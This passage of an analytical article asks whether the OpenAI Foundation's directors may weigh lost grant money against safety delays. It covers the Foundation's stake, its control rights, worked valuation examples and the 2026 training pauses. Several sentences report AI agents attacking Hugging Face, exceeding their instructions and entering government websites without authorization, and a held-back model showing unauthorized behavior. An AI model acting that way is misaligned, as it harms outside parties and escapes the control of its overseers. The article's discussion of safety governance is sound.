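# Forgone charitable value as an argument against safety delays at OpenAI

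## The OpenAI Foundation, its shares and its powers

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth consists of shares in the company and rights to more of them, and it plans to use that wealth to fund grants for medical research and other causes. When OpenAI holds back a new model because the model may be dangerous, the company may lose sales and investors may offer less for its shares, which would leave the Foundation poorer. Whether the Foundation's directors may treat that loss as a reason against holding the model back is a question of both law and ethics, and the answer depends a good deal on OpenAI's unusual structure.

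### A charity, a company and the people who watch over them

A charitable nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It may earn a surplus, but it must spend that money on the purpose written into its founding documents and cannot pay it out as profit. In return, the tax authorities exempt most of its income. According to an Associated Press report published by TRT World as *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, lawyers in this field watch two rules most closely: a charity's main activities must advance its charitable mission, and its work must not enrich private persons. When OpenAI applied for charitable status in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it had no plans to develop commercial products.

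The directors of a charity, like those of a company, owe it fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and attend properly to their decisions. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organization ahead of their own interests and anyone else's. In an ordinary company, this ultimately means loyalty to the stockholders. A charity has no stockholders, so its directors owe loyalty to its purpose and to the people that purpose is supposed to help. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed just before its latest restructuring, states that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the nonprofit's public beneficiaries, in accordance with the law of Delaware, the state that chartered it.

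Stockholders can vote directors out or sue them, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to do either. American law therefore relies on the state attorney general to enforce such duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries and identifies the beneficiaries of this one as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar role because the Foundation does business and holds assets there. His office supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets.

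OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Unlike directors of a conventional company, who run it for the benefit of its stockholders, directors of a PBC have to balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. The law does not specify how much weight each gets. OpenAI Group's charter names the same mission as the Foundation's, so on paper the charity and the company share one purpose.

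### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit kept control, but its own charitable work shrank sharply. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million a year later, according to the tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Investors in the subsidiary could earn returns only up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Apart from that right, the nonprofit had very little financial stake in the subsidiary. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, puts its equity at about 2%, based on reporting from 2023.

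In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to reconsider, and in 2025 it proposed a plan that left the nonprofit in charge. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis to review the terms. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which replaced capped claims on the business with ordinary shares. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26% of OpenAI Group after the deal, a stake then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

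This exchange changed how a setback at the company affects the charity. Under the cap, the nonprofit's main claim began only where the investors' claims ended, and nobody could calculate its value from the price of a funding round. The Foundation now holds the same type of stock as every other holder. If investors mark OpenAI down by a tenth, the Foundation's stake loses a tenth of its value. On the day the new structure took effect, board chair Bret Taylor presented this connection as a merit in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and that the nonprofit will use the stake to fund its philanthropy. He did not discuss what happens if the company does less well because it chose to be careful.

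A quarter of a company's stock does not ordinarily bring control of the company. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, the Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, these shares carry the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, together with a power to remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

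- change the statement of its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create, with limited exceptions, other shares that vote on directors.

Only the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, but it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in control of the company or to a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint the directors.

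None of these powers depends on the share price or on how many ordinary shares the Foundation has. If a delay halved the value of its stake, the Foundation would have less money but the same vetoes and the same power to appoint directors. At least as long as it keeps the Class N shares, it therefore cannot argue that it must protect its holding to keep protecting its mission. A charity could argue this if it kept control only by owning more than half of a company's votes.

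The Foundation can also act more directly through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models and can halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. It belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, although most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect.

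The two attorneys general sought fair financial treatment for the nonprofit as well as safety. The Delaware Department of Justice lists three aims for its review: that the safety mission should come first, undiluted by the for-profit company's financial interests; that the nonprofit should keep control; and that the nonprofit should be treated fairly in the transaction, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". California consented on condition, among other things, that the recapitalization was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that he had secured concessions on both the proper use of charitable assets and the priority of safety. The officials who speak for the beneficiaries have therefore treated the size of the charity's holding as worth defending, but they also obtained a charter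 provision that keeps stockholders' financial interests out of decisions on safety and security. The argument about delays arises from the tension between these two positions, because if $130 billion is held in trust for humanity, it seems odd to say that its trustees should not mind losing some of it.

### What the shares are worth

The most recent official figure comes from the Foundation's tax return for 2025, which The New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times article at length. The Foundation started 2025 with some $14 million. On 31 December 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in equity in the company and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. The total of $167 billion makes it the largest US charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.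 The 26% stake that OpenAI announced in October 2025 includes the equity but not the rights.

The Foundation could spend very little of this immediately. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of the original valuation was equity, not cash available for grants. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, so they have no daily price. Their reported value comes from what investors agree to pay when the company raises money, so it can stay fixed for months and then jump.

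Several such jumps have happened, or nearly happened, since the date of the tax return. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced new funding and said that the valuation lifted the Foundation's stake to over $180 billion. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. The Foundation's wealth can't be calculated as 26% of that valuation, or about $221 billion, because a company that raises money issues new shares, which dilute the old ones. Someone who owns 26 of a company's 100 shares owns less than 23% of it once the company has sold 15 more to other people. How much the Foundation's stake has been diluted depends on whether it bought any of the new stock, how quickly the committed money turned into shares and how much stock employees received in the meantime.

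The Foundation's current percentage is not public. OpenAI gives the 26% only as of the closing of the recapitalization. The exact current percentage can't be calculated from the $180 billion figure either, because OpenAI said "over" $180 billion, which is a minimum, and said it before the round had closed.

Later valuations are even less certain. In September 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December demand had fallen short and the company was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report that draws on the Financial Times. Exame attributes the drop partly to investors' doubts about spending on AI and about OpenAI's losses. That round had not closed, and OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.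 If the round closes at the lower price, the Foundation's shares will probably still be worth much more than at the end of 2025. But the valuation OpenAI sought fell by at least $150 billion in under three months, and any estimate of what a particular delay cost the Foundation has to separate the delay's effect from movements of this size.

### Safety delays

A safety delay here means a pause in training, a postponed or cancelled release, or a restricted rollout, chosen to reduce risk. The company's managers, its board or the SSC may decide on one. A launch that slips because a data centre is late is not a safety delay, even though it may hurt the share price just as much, because nobody chose to give up money for safety. Real delays can have mixed motives, since a model that is not yet safe is often unfinished in other ways, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep a dangerous product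 off the market.

For an ordinary investor, a safety delay means a private financial loss. The Foundation, however, can serve its mission both by giving money away and by using its control to see that OpenAI builds AI well. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specializes in nonprofits, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WTOP News, that people tend to focus on whether the value OpenAI creates goes to charitable ends. He thought it equally important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity as its founders envisioned. A director can usually hope for both, but a safety delay may make the product better for humanity while leaving less money for charity.

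Suppose the SSC is considering delaying a model for six months, and the delay would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares by several billion dollars. Some of that money would have gone to research on diseases or to protecting people from the harms of AI. May the Foundation's directors count those lost grants as a reason against the delay, and if so, how much should the grants weigh against the harm the delay might prevent?

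## The argument from lost grants, premise by premise

A director who wanted to count lost grants against a six-month delay would have to reason in five steps:

1. The delay lowers the value of the Foundation's stake.
2. A less valuable stake pays for smaller grants.
3. Smaller grants mean less progress on the mission.
4. The directors may, or must, count that loss when they decide about the delay.
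5. The directors therefore have a reason against the delay.

The forgone-grants argument combines two claims about money with one about what advances the mission and one about the directors' duties. If any of them is false in a particular case, the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion is only that the directors have a reason not to delay, so they could accept all four claims and the conclusion and still vote for the delay. Surgeons similarly have a reason not to operate, because surgery hurts and sometimes kills, but they often operate anyway.

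The claims about money depend on comparing the delay with what would have happened without it. Suppose the Foundation's stake grows from $180 billion to $200 billion while OpenAI holds a model back. If the stake would otherwise have reached $210 billion, the delay has cost $10 billion, even though the Foundation is richer than before. If the model would instead have caused an accident that drove customers away and left the stake at $150 billion, the delay has made the Foundation money. A less valuable stake also doesn't automatically mean smaller grants. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about a fortieth of one percent of its year-end holdings, so a fall of several billion dollars would not by itself have forced it to cut anything.

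Whether smaller grants set back the mission depends on which grants disappear. The Foundation's first commitment, of $25 billion, covers health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. Resilience work clearly serves a mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but health research is a less obvious fit. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, host Rob Wiblin called it a worthy cause but "somewhat divorced" from the charity's original purpose, unless the research uses AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), reviewing OpenAI's first year under the new structure, judged that all the grant areas announced so far fit the mission. On Wiblin's stricter reading, it is doubtful that losing some cancer research to a delay would set back the mission, though it would still be a loss to the world.

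Even grants that clearly serve the mission might serve it less than the power to delay does. In an open letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote that no amount of money would advance the nonprofit's purpose more than control over one of the world's leading AI companies. The letter opposed a plan to exchange control for shares and did not discuss delays. But a director who releases a dangerous model to protect grants makes a similar trade on a smaller scale, because she chooses money over using her control. The letter's claim is too strong, since control helps humanity only if directors use it well, and a large enough sum could outweigh a slight improvement in safety.

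### A consideration or a duty

The argument has a weak and a strong version, which differ in what step 4 requires of directors. In the weak version, lost grants are one consideration among several. In the strong version, directors have a duty to protect the endowment, and a costly delay breaches that duty unless something more important overrides it.

The weak version needs all four premises, but only in a modest form. The delay has to make the charity somewhat poorer on average, this has to shrink some grants, those grants have to do some good for the mission, and the law has to allow directors to consider the loss. Even if these effects are tiny, the lost grants still carry a little weight. A legal obligation to consider them would still support only the weak version, because a director can consider a loss and then accept it.

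The strong version requires the premise that directors are obliged to avoid the loss. It doesn't need the claims about grants and the mission, because if directors must preserve the endowment, a fall in its value is a failing whether or not any grant shrinks. But the natural reason for a charity to preserve its endowment is that the endowment pays for progress on the mission. If the duty exists for that reason, directors also have to consider what the delay itself would do for the mission and weigh that against the loss, as in the weak version.

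A rule quoted in the open letter from Not For Private Gain could be used to support the strong version. Under this rule, an act is outside the nonprofit's powers if it poses an identifiable threat to the nonprofit's charitable goals or "jeopardizes its assets". The campaign used the rule to argue that the nonprofit could not give up control, but an opponent of a delay could claim that a $10 billion fall in the stake's value jeopardizes the nonprofit's assets. However, the rule also protects the charity's goals, so it could equally count against releasing a dangerous model. And if every fall in the share price jeopardized the charity's assets, the Foundation could never approve anything that made OpenAI less profitable, however much good it did.

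Losing an asset also differs from holding one whose price falls. More than 60 organizations joined the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, wanted assets created for public benefit to keep serving the public. Even if a delay lowers the price of the Foundation's shares, the Foundation still owns all of them.

Both versions must be consistent with the mission-only rule, a provision in OpenAI Group's charter against considering stockholders' pecuniary (financial) interests in safety and security decisions. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, a defender of the argument has to claim either that a charity's interest in its grants is not pecuniary or that the rule does not bind the Foundation's own directors.

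### Four arguments it resembles

Several common objections to safety delays sound like the forgone-grants argument, but only that argument depends on the Foundation owning ordinary shares. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares and bought government bonds the day before the SSC voted, keeping only the Class N shares that give it control, a delay could hardly affect its grants, and the forgone-grants argument would no longer apply.

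This may look like a reason to distrust the argument, because the sale would remove one of the reasons for releasing the model without changing how dangerous the model is. A defender can reply that it matters who bears a loss. After the sale, private investors, rather than a charity, would lose the same billions.

**Investors lose money.** This objection still applies after the sale, because whoever holds the shares still loses. At the October 2025 ownership percentages, other stockholders lose nearly three dollars for every dollar the Foundation loses, so most of the commercial pressure on the SSC is likely to come from them. In the 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin worried that the committee's members would need a lot of courage to block a release when Microsoft had so much money invested in the company. Investors did have warning, because when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced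 that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of some or all of their financial stake. Lost medical research makes a more sympathetic case than lost returns, though, so a director who hears about lost research should check whether the speaker is really worried about returns.

**The delay postpones the benefits of the technology.** If a new model could help scientists find a cure, patients may die while OpenAI holds the model back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme form of this worry in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that every year's delay in developing advanced technology loses enormous value, because such technology could eventually sustain a vast number of good lives. But a disaster that permanently ended humanity's prospects would lose far more value than any likely delay, so he concluded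 that, on a utilitarian view, even a small reduction in that risk would justify waiting a very long time.

The argument that a safety delay would hold up cures does not depend on who owns OpenAI. It is easy to confuse with the forgone-grants argument because the Foundation also funds medical research, and in both cases patients wait. But the two losses can occur separately. If OpenAI gave a model to medical researchers but kept it from the public, it would preserve much of the medical benefit but lose sales, and the Foundation might have less to give away. Conversely, a delay might not lower investors' valuation of OpenAI, leaving the grants untouched while a cure arrived six months late.

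**A less careful rival would take the lead.** The OpenAI Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. Someone who trusts OpenAI more than its competitors could therefore object to any delay that lets a competitor overtake it, regardless of who owns OpenAI's shares. Wiblin raised a related argument with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and helped write Not For Private Gain's reports. Wiblin suggested that a board that trusts its own safety committee might accept weaker control over AGI in return for the investment OpenAI needs to stay competitive.

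Whitmer found this reasonable if OpenAI was the more responsible company, but he doubted that it had been struggling to attract money under its old structure. Wiblin did not believe that OpenAI had shown itself to be more responsible than Anthropic, and he doubted that it had shown itself to be more responsible than Google. The Charter also limits this objection, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with and help any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first.

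**Revenue pays for safety research.** OpenAI Group needs money to employ safety researchers and give them computing power, and a delay may reduce its income. But any loss would fall on the company's budget, and would be the same if the Foundation held only bonds. The separation is less clear for the Foundation's own AI resilience grants, which could shrink if its stake lost value. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety", according to Not For Private Gain. If he is right, the Foundation does not pay for the safety work most exposed to lost revenue.

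A director can accept several of these objections at once, but she should not count the same benefit twice. If she has already counted a treatment that the model would make possible, she can't count it again as a result of the Foundation's grants. The forgone-grants argument covers only the extra progress that the grants would have bought.

### Who has come close to making it

Taylor's remark that the company's success will pay for philanthropy is the closest OpenAI's own statements come to the forgone-grants argument. In the same announcement, he wrote that the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The argument matters only when the two conflict. Taken literally, Taylor's statement rules that out, because a delay that helped the mission would help the business too.

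His testimony in the Musk case comes a little closer to the argument. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrow, so the answer may mean little. But a director who sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker will be more troubled by lost grants than one who sees it as OpenAI's overseer.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the nonprofit now has a financial reason to favor speed where caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. The warning concerns the Foundation's warrant, not its existing stake. As the campaign reads the terms, the tenfold rise in the share price must happen within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 17% a year. A delay that made OpenAI 2% less valuable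 would cost the Foundation 2% of its stake's value, but a delay that pushed the tenfold rise past the deadline would cost it the whole warrant. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't tell how strong this incentive is. The campaign was predicting a bias and did not suggest that directors would be right to give in to it.

*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical campaign, published in November 2026, attributes the conflict of interest to the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they are supposed to put the mission first while seeking higher valuations. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would also join the SSC and attend the company's board as a non-voting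 observer. Directors who serve only the charity have no duties to the company's investors, but the forgone-grants argument still applies to them because it appeals to the charity's own interests.

A reader's comment on *USD1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that urged the Foundation to give its money away faster, comes closest to the strong version. The commenter described the stake as "humanity's endowment" and thought that spending it early could be very costly, since grantees might prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 today. For $100 to grow to $10,000 in that time, the stake would have to more than double every year. At that rate, a delay that set back all of OpenAI's growth by six months would leave the stake about a third smaller on any given date, although holding back one model would rarely set growth back that far.

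However, the comment was about when to spend, not about safety. The post's author replied that if OpenAI transformed the world with much more powerful AI, the Foundation would become far wealthier but also irrelevant. If so, the Foundation's grants would matter least in the future where its stake was worth the most, which weakens the claim that a smaller endowment means less progress on the mission.

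No director, lawyer or commentator seems to have stated all five steps in public, though an academic article could have done so without attracting much notice. Because boards deliberate in private, this is only weak evidence about what directors think. The little public information about the SSC gives no sign that lost grants have held it back. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, and had caused others by asking for more information, without meeting any pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, noted a lack of detail about when and why the committee used these powers, so it is unclear whether either request came after October 2025, when the nonprofit first had a large stake to lose.

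## What a delay does to the value of the stake

A share is worth roughly what investors expect the company to earn from now on, with later earnings counting for less. A safety delay can lower the value of the Foundation's stake by postponing income or driving customers away for good, and it can raise that value by preventing a costly accident. The first step of the forgone-grants argument therefore holds only when the losses are larger than the gain.

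### A worked example

This example uses round numbers rather than estimates. Suppose OpenAI Group would be worth $1,000 billion if no accident happened, and the Foundation owns 25% of it, or $250 billion. Suppose also that the company holds a model back for six months.

Investors would rather have a dollar today than a dollar next year. The discount rate is the yearly return they demand for waiting and for bearing risk. At a continuously compounded rate of 15% a year, a dollar that arrives six months late is worth e^(−0.15 × 0.5), or about 93 cents. If the delay pushed all of the company's future income back by six months, the company would lose about 7.2% of its value and the Foundation's stake would lose $18 billion. (With interest compounded once a year, the loss would be 6.7%, or about $17 billion.)

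Holding back one model would rarely cost that much, because customers keep paying for the models already on sale. If just a fifth of future income depended on the new model, the stake would lose $3.6 billion in value. A two-week delay to all income would reduce the stake's value by about $1.4 billion.

On the other hand, the company has to keep paying its staff and suppliers while it waits. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. Another six months of spending at that rate, before the new income began, would reduce the stake's value by a further $5 billion or more. OpenAI could probably afford the wait, since a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate. The size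 of this reserve matters to the Foundation because a company that runs short of money may have to sell new shares cheaply, which dilutes the existing holders.

A director who expected OpenAI to grow much faster than 15% a year would estimate a larger loss. If the stake more than doubled every year, as the Effective Altruism Forum commenter imagined, a six-month setback would reduce its value by about $80 billion. But if most investors expected such growth, they would already have bid up the share price, and the stake would grow more slowly from then on.

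Losing customers permanently can reduce the stake's value more than getting their business later. If rivals permanently took 10% of the company's business, the stake would lose $25 billion, and it would not recover when the model came out. How likely this is depends on how easily customers switch, and in OpenAI's market they seem to switch fairly easily. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model was taking market share soon after its release in late November, according to data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. She adds that Anthropic had gained many business customers. But easy switching also lets customers come back, so a loss during a delay may not be permanent.

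Customers also have less reason to leave if rivals slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that his company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model.

Finally, suppose that releasing the model immediately carries a 10% chance of an accident that would destroy 60% of the company's value, through lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban. If six months of safety work removes that risk, the delay saves 6% of the company's value on average, including $15 billion of the stake's value. This counts only the damage to the company. Most of the harm from a large cyberattack, for example, would fall on other people, and it would lower the share price only to the extent that those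 people could make OpenAI pay for it or customers left because of it.

The $15 billion gain to the stake also depends on the delay fixing the problem. If OpenAI released the model six months later with the same risk, it would only have postponed any accident, and the gain would shrink to about $1 billion.

The table combines these effects under several sets of assumptions. Where rivals take business, adding the effects together slightly overstates the total loss, because the company would lose a tenth of a value that the delay had already reduced.

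| Assumptions | Income arrives later | Customers lost for good | Accident avoided | Change in the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals also wait | −$18 billion | 0 | +$15 billion | −$3 billion |
| Rivals take 10% of the business | −$18 billion | −$25 billion | +$15 billion | −$28 billion |
| Rivals also wait; the accident risk is 20% | −$18 billion | 0 | +$30 billion | +$12 billion |
| Rivals also wait; the discount rate is 8% | −$10 billion | 0 | +$15 billion | +$5 billion |
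| Rivals also wait; the delay only postpones the accident | −$18 billion | 0 | +$1 billion | −$17 billion |

Each percentage point of accident risk that the delay removes adds $1.5 billion to the value of the stake. If rivals also wait, the delay has to remove more than 12 percentage points of risk to raise the stake's value overall. If rivals instead take a tenth of OpenAI's business, it has to remove about 29 points.

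The SSC therefore can't work out what a delay costs the charity without estimating how dangerous the model is, which is the same estimate it needs for its safety decision. A director who counted only the late income in the first row would put the loss at $18 billion when it was $3 billion.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI held back training or releases several times in August and September 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until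 it had the right safeguards, which could also delay any release.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a second measure, prompted partly by an attack by its AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

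OpenAI said that it "incurred great cost" in tightening its security, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but work on products for customers continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size. Two other costs may matter more. The higher standards significantly delayed research, and the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The research delays postpone income, but the monitoring remains an expense after the delay ends.

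By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026) it acknowledged that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over the previous weeks. It also restricted the rollout, offering the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers first. A restricted rollout usually costs less than a full delay, because the company can sell most of the product immediately. OpenAI still gave up some early income, since security products are one of the businesses it is trying to build.

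Astra then attracted more use than OpenAI could comfortably serve. By 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough computing power for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position loses less by holding back another model, because it would struggle to serve the extra customers anyway. A pause in training might even free computing power for people waiting to pay.

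OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in the last full week of September, just after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. It had also done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026).

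The shelved release would probably affect revenue sooner than the training pause, because OpenAI was about to sell the finished model, while a pause reduces income only from the time the next model would have been ready. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may also have protected some income, since businesses are unlikely to want an agent that ignores the limits they set.

### Why the valuations can't isolate the effect

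OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, and in late September it was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Young (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* that OpenAI had cut its target to $1.25 trillion by 23 October, after investors objected during a sell-off in AI shares. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that OpenAI still hoped to raise up to $30 billion at that point. It later lowered the amount to $20 billion.

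It would be a mistake to credit the August pause with the rise of almost $550 billion between the March and September figures, or to blame the September pause and the shelved model for the $150 billion fall between September and October, partly because the figures measure different things. Investors paid the March price, while the two later figures are what OpenAI hoped they would pay. A company may cut an asking price because it was too ambitious, even if nothing about the business has changed.

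Many other things also changed between the figures. Investors had OpenAI's losses to consider. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, which draws on the Financial Times. The market had also cooled. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a quarter below early expectations of about $2 trillion. OpenAI's cut was about 11%, so much of the drop in its asking price may have had nothing to do with its own delays.

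The effect of a short delay would be hard to see among movements of this size. At a discount rate of 15%, delaying all of a $1.4 trillion company's income by two weeks lowers the company's value by about $8 billion. The cut in OpenAI's asking price was almost 19 times as large.

An announced delay also gives investors other news. On 7 August they learned that Astra might come out late and that it might be extraordinarily capable. If they had offered more for OpenAI's shares the next day, the delay could still have lowered the shares' value, but by less than the news about the model's abilities raised it.

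Economists often handle such problems with an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved just after an announcement with how similar shares moved. OpenAI's shares have no daily price, so a researcher would need a substitute, such as the shares of Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. Oracle's shares rose 5.3% on 29 September, the day after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a report that OpenAI's yearly revenue was approaching $70 billion also came out on 29 September, and an analyst quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* called OpenAI's growth a very good sign for Oracle. Nine days later, Axios put the revenue figure about $20 billion lower.

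Anthropic offers a better test, because its shares had been trading for 11 days when it announced its own six-week delay. On 4 December they stood 45% above their offer price, so the announcement had not driven investors away. But a proper study would have to compare daily prices and allow for the statement on limiting superintelligence that OpenAI published a few hours after Amodei's.

OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 because it wanted to deal with safety concerns, PYMNTS reports. Investors may offer less for shares that they can't easily sell until later, even if every model comes out on time. But weak demand for AI shares also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, so it is unclear how much of any resulting loss in value to attribute to safety.

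### Conflicting reports about revenue

Revenue might show more directly whether OpenAI lost business, but the published figures conflict. Most are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period, often a single month, to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

In August, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was more than $40 billion (*OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion*, Semafor, 2026), about three times the $13 billion of a year earlier (*An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye, 2026).

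Axios first reported the figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue on 29 September, citing unnamed sources (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Reuters confirmed it the same day with an unnamed source of its own, though both outlets could have spoken to the same person. On 8 October Axios revised the figure to $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). In early December The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported a run rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

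OpenAI's sales therefore did not fall from $70 billion to $50 billion after the September pause; the higher figure was either wrong or counted revenue differently. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's own statement, reported by Sky News Arabia, that its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If the run rate was a little under $30 billion at the start of July, it could have passed $40 billion in August and reached $50 billion by the end of September. To reach $70 billion, it would have had to start July at around $40 billion, barely grow until the middle of August and then grow by about 70% in six weeks.

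The two flat months that followed are harder to explain. They began just as OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delays may have contributed. But the Journal put at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release. Several early testers disliked it, and one would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Releasing a model quickly does not guarantee income, because customers may turn away if it disappoints them.

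A defender of the forgone-grants argument could reply that GPT-6.1 Astra might have sold better, or that customers left because OpenAI had nothing new to offer in October. OpenAI may also have made GPT-6.2 more cautious after its trouble with the earlier model. Jain had described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it too quick to give up. If users disliked the added caution, safety measures would have caused some of the poor reception. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the shortfall came from the delays without knowing what the shelved model would have earned.

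### The competitive cost that OpenAI reported

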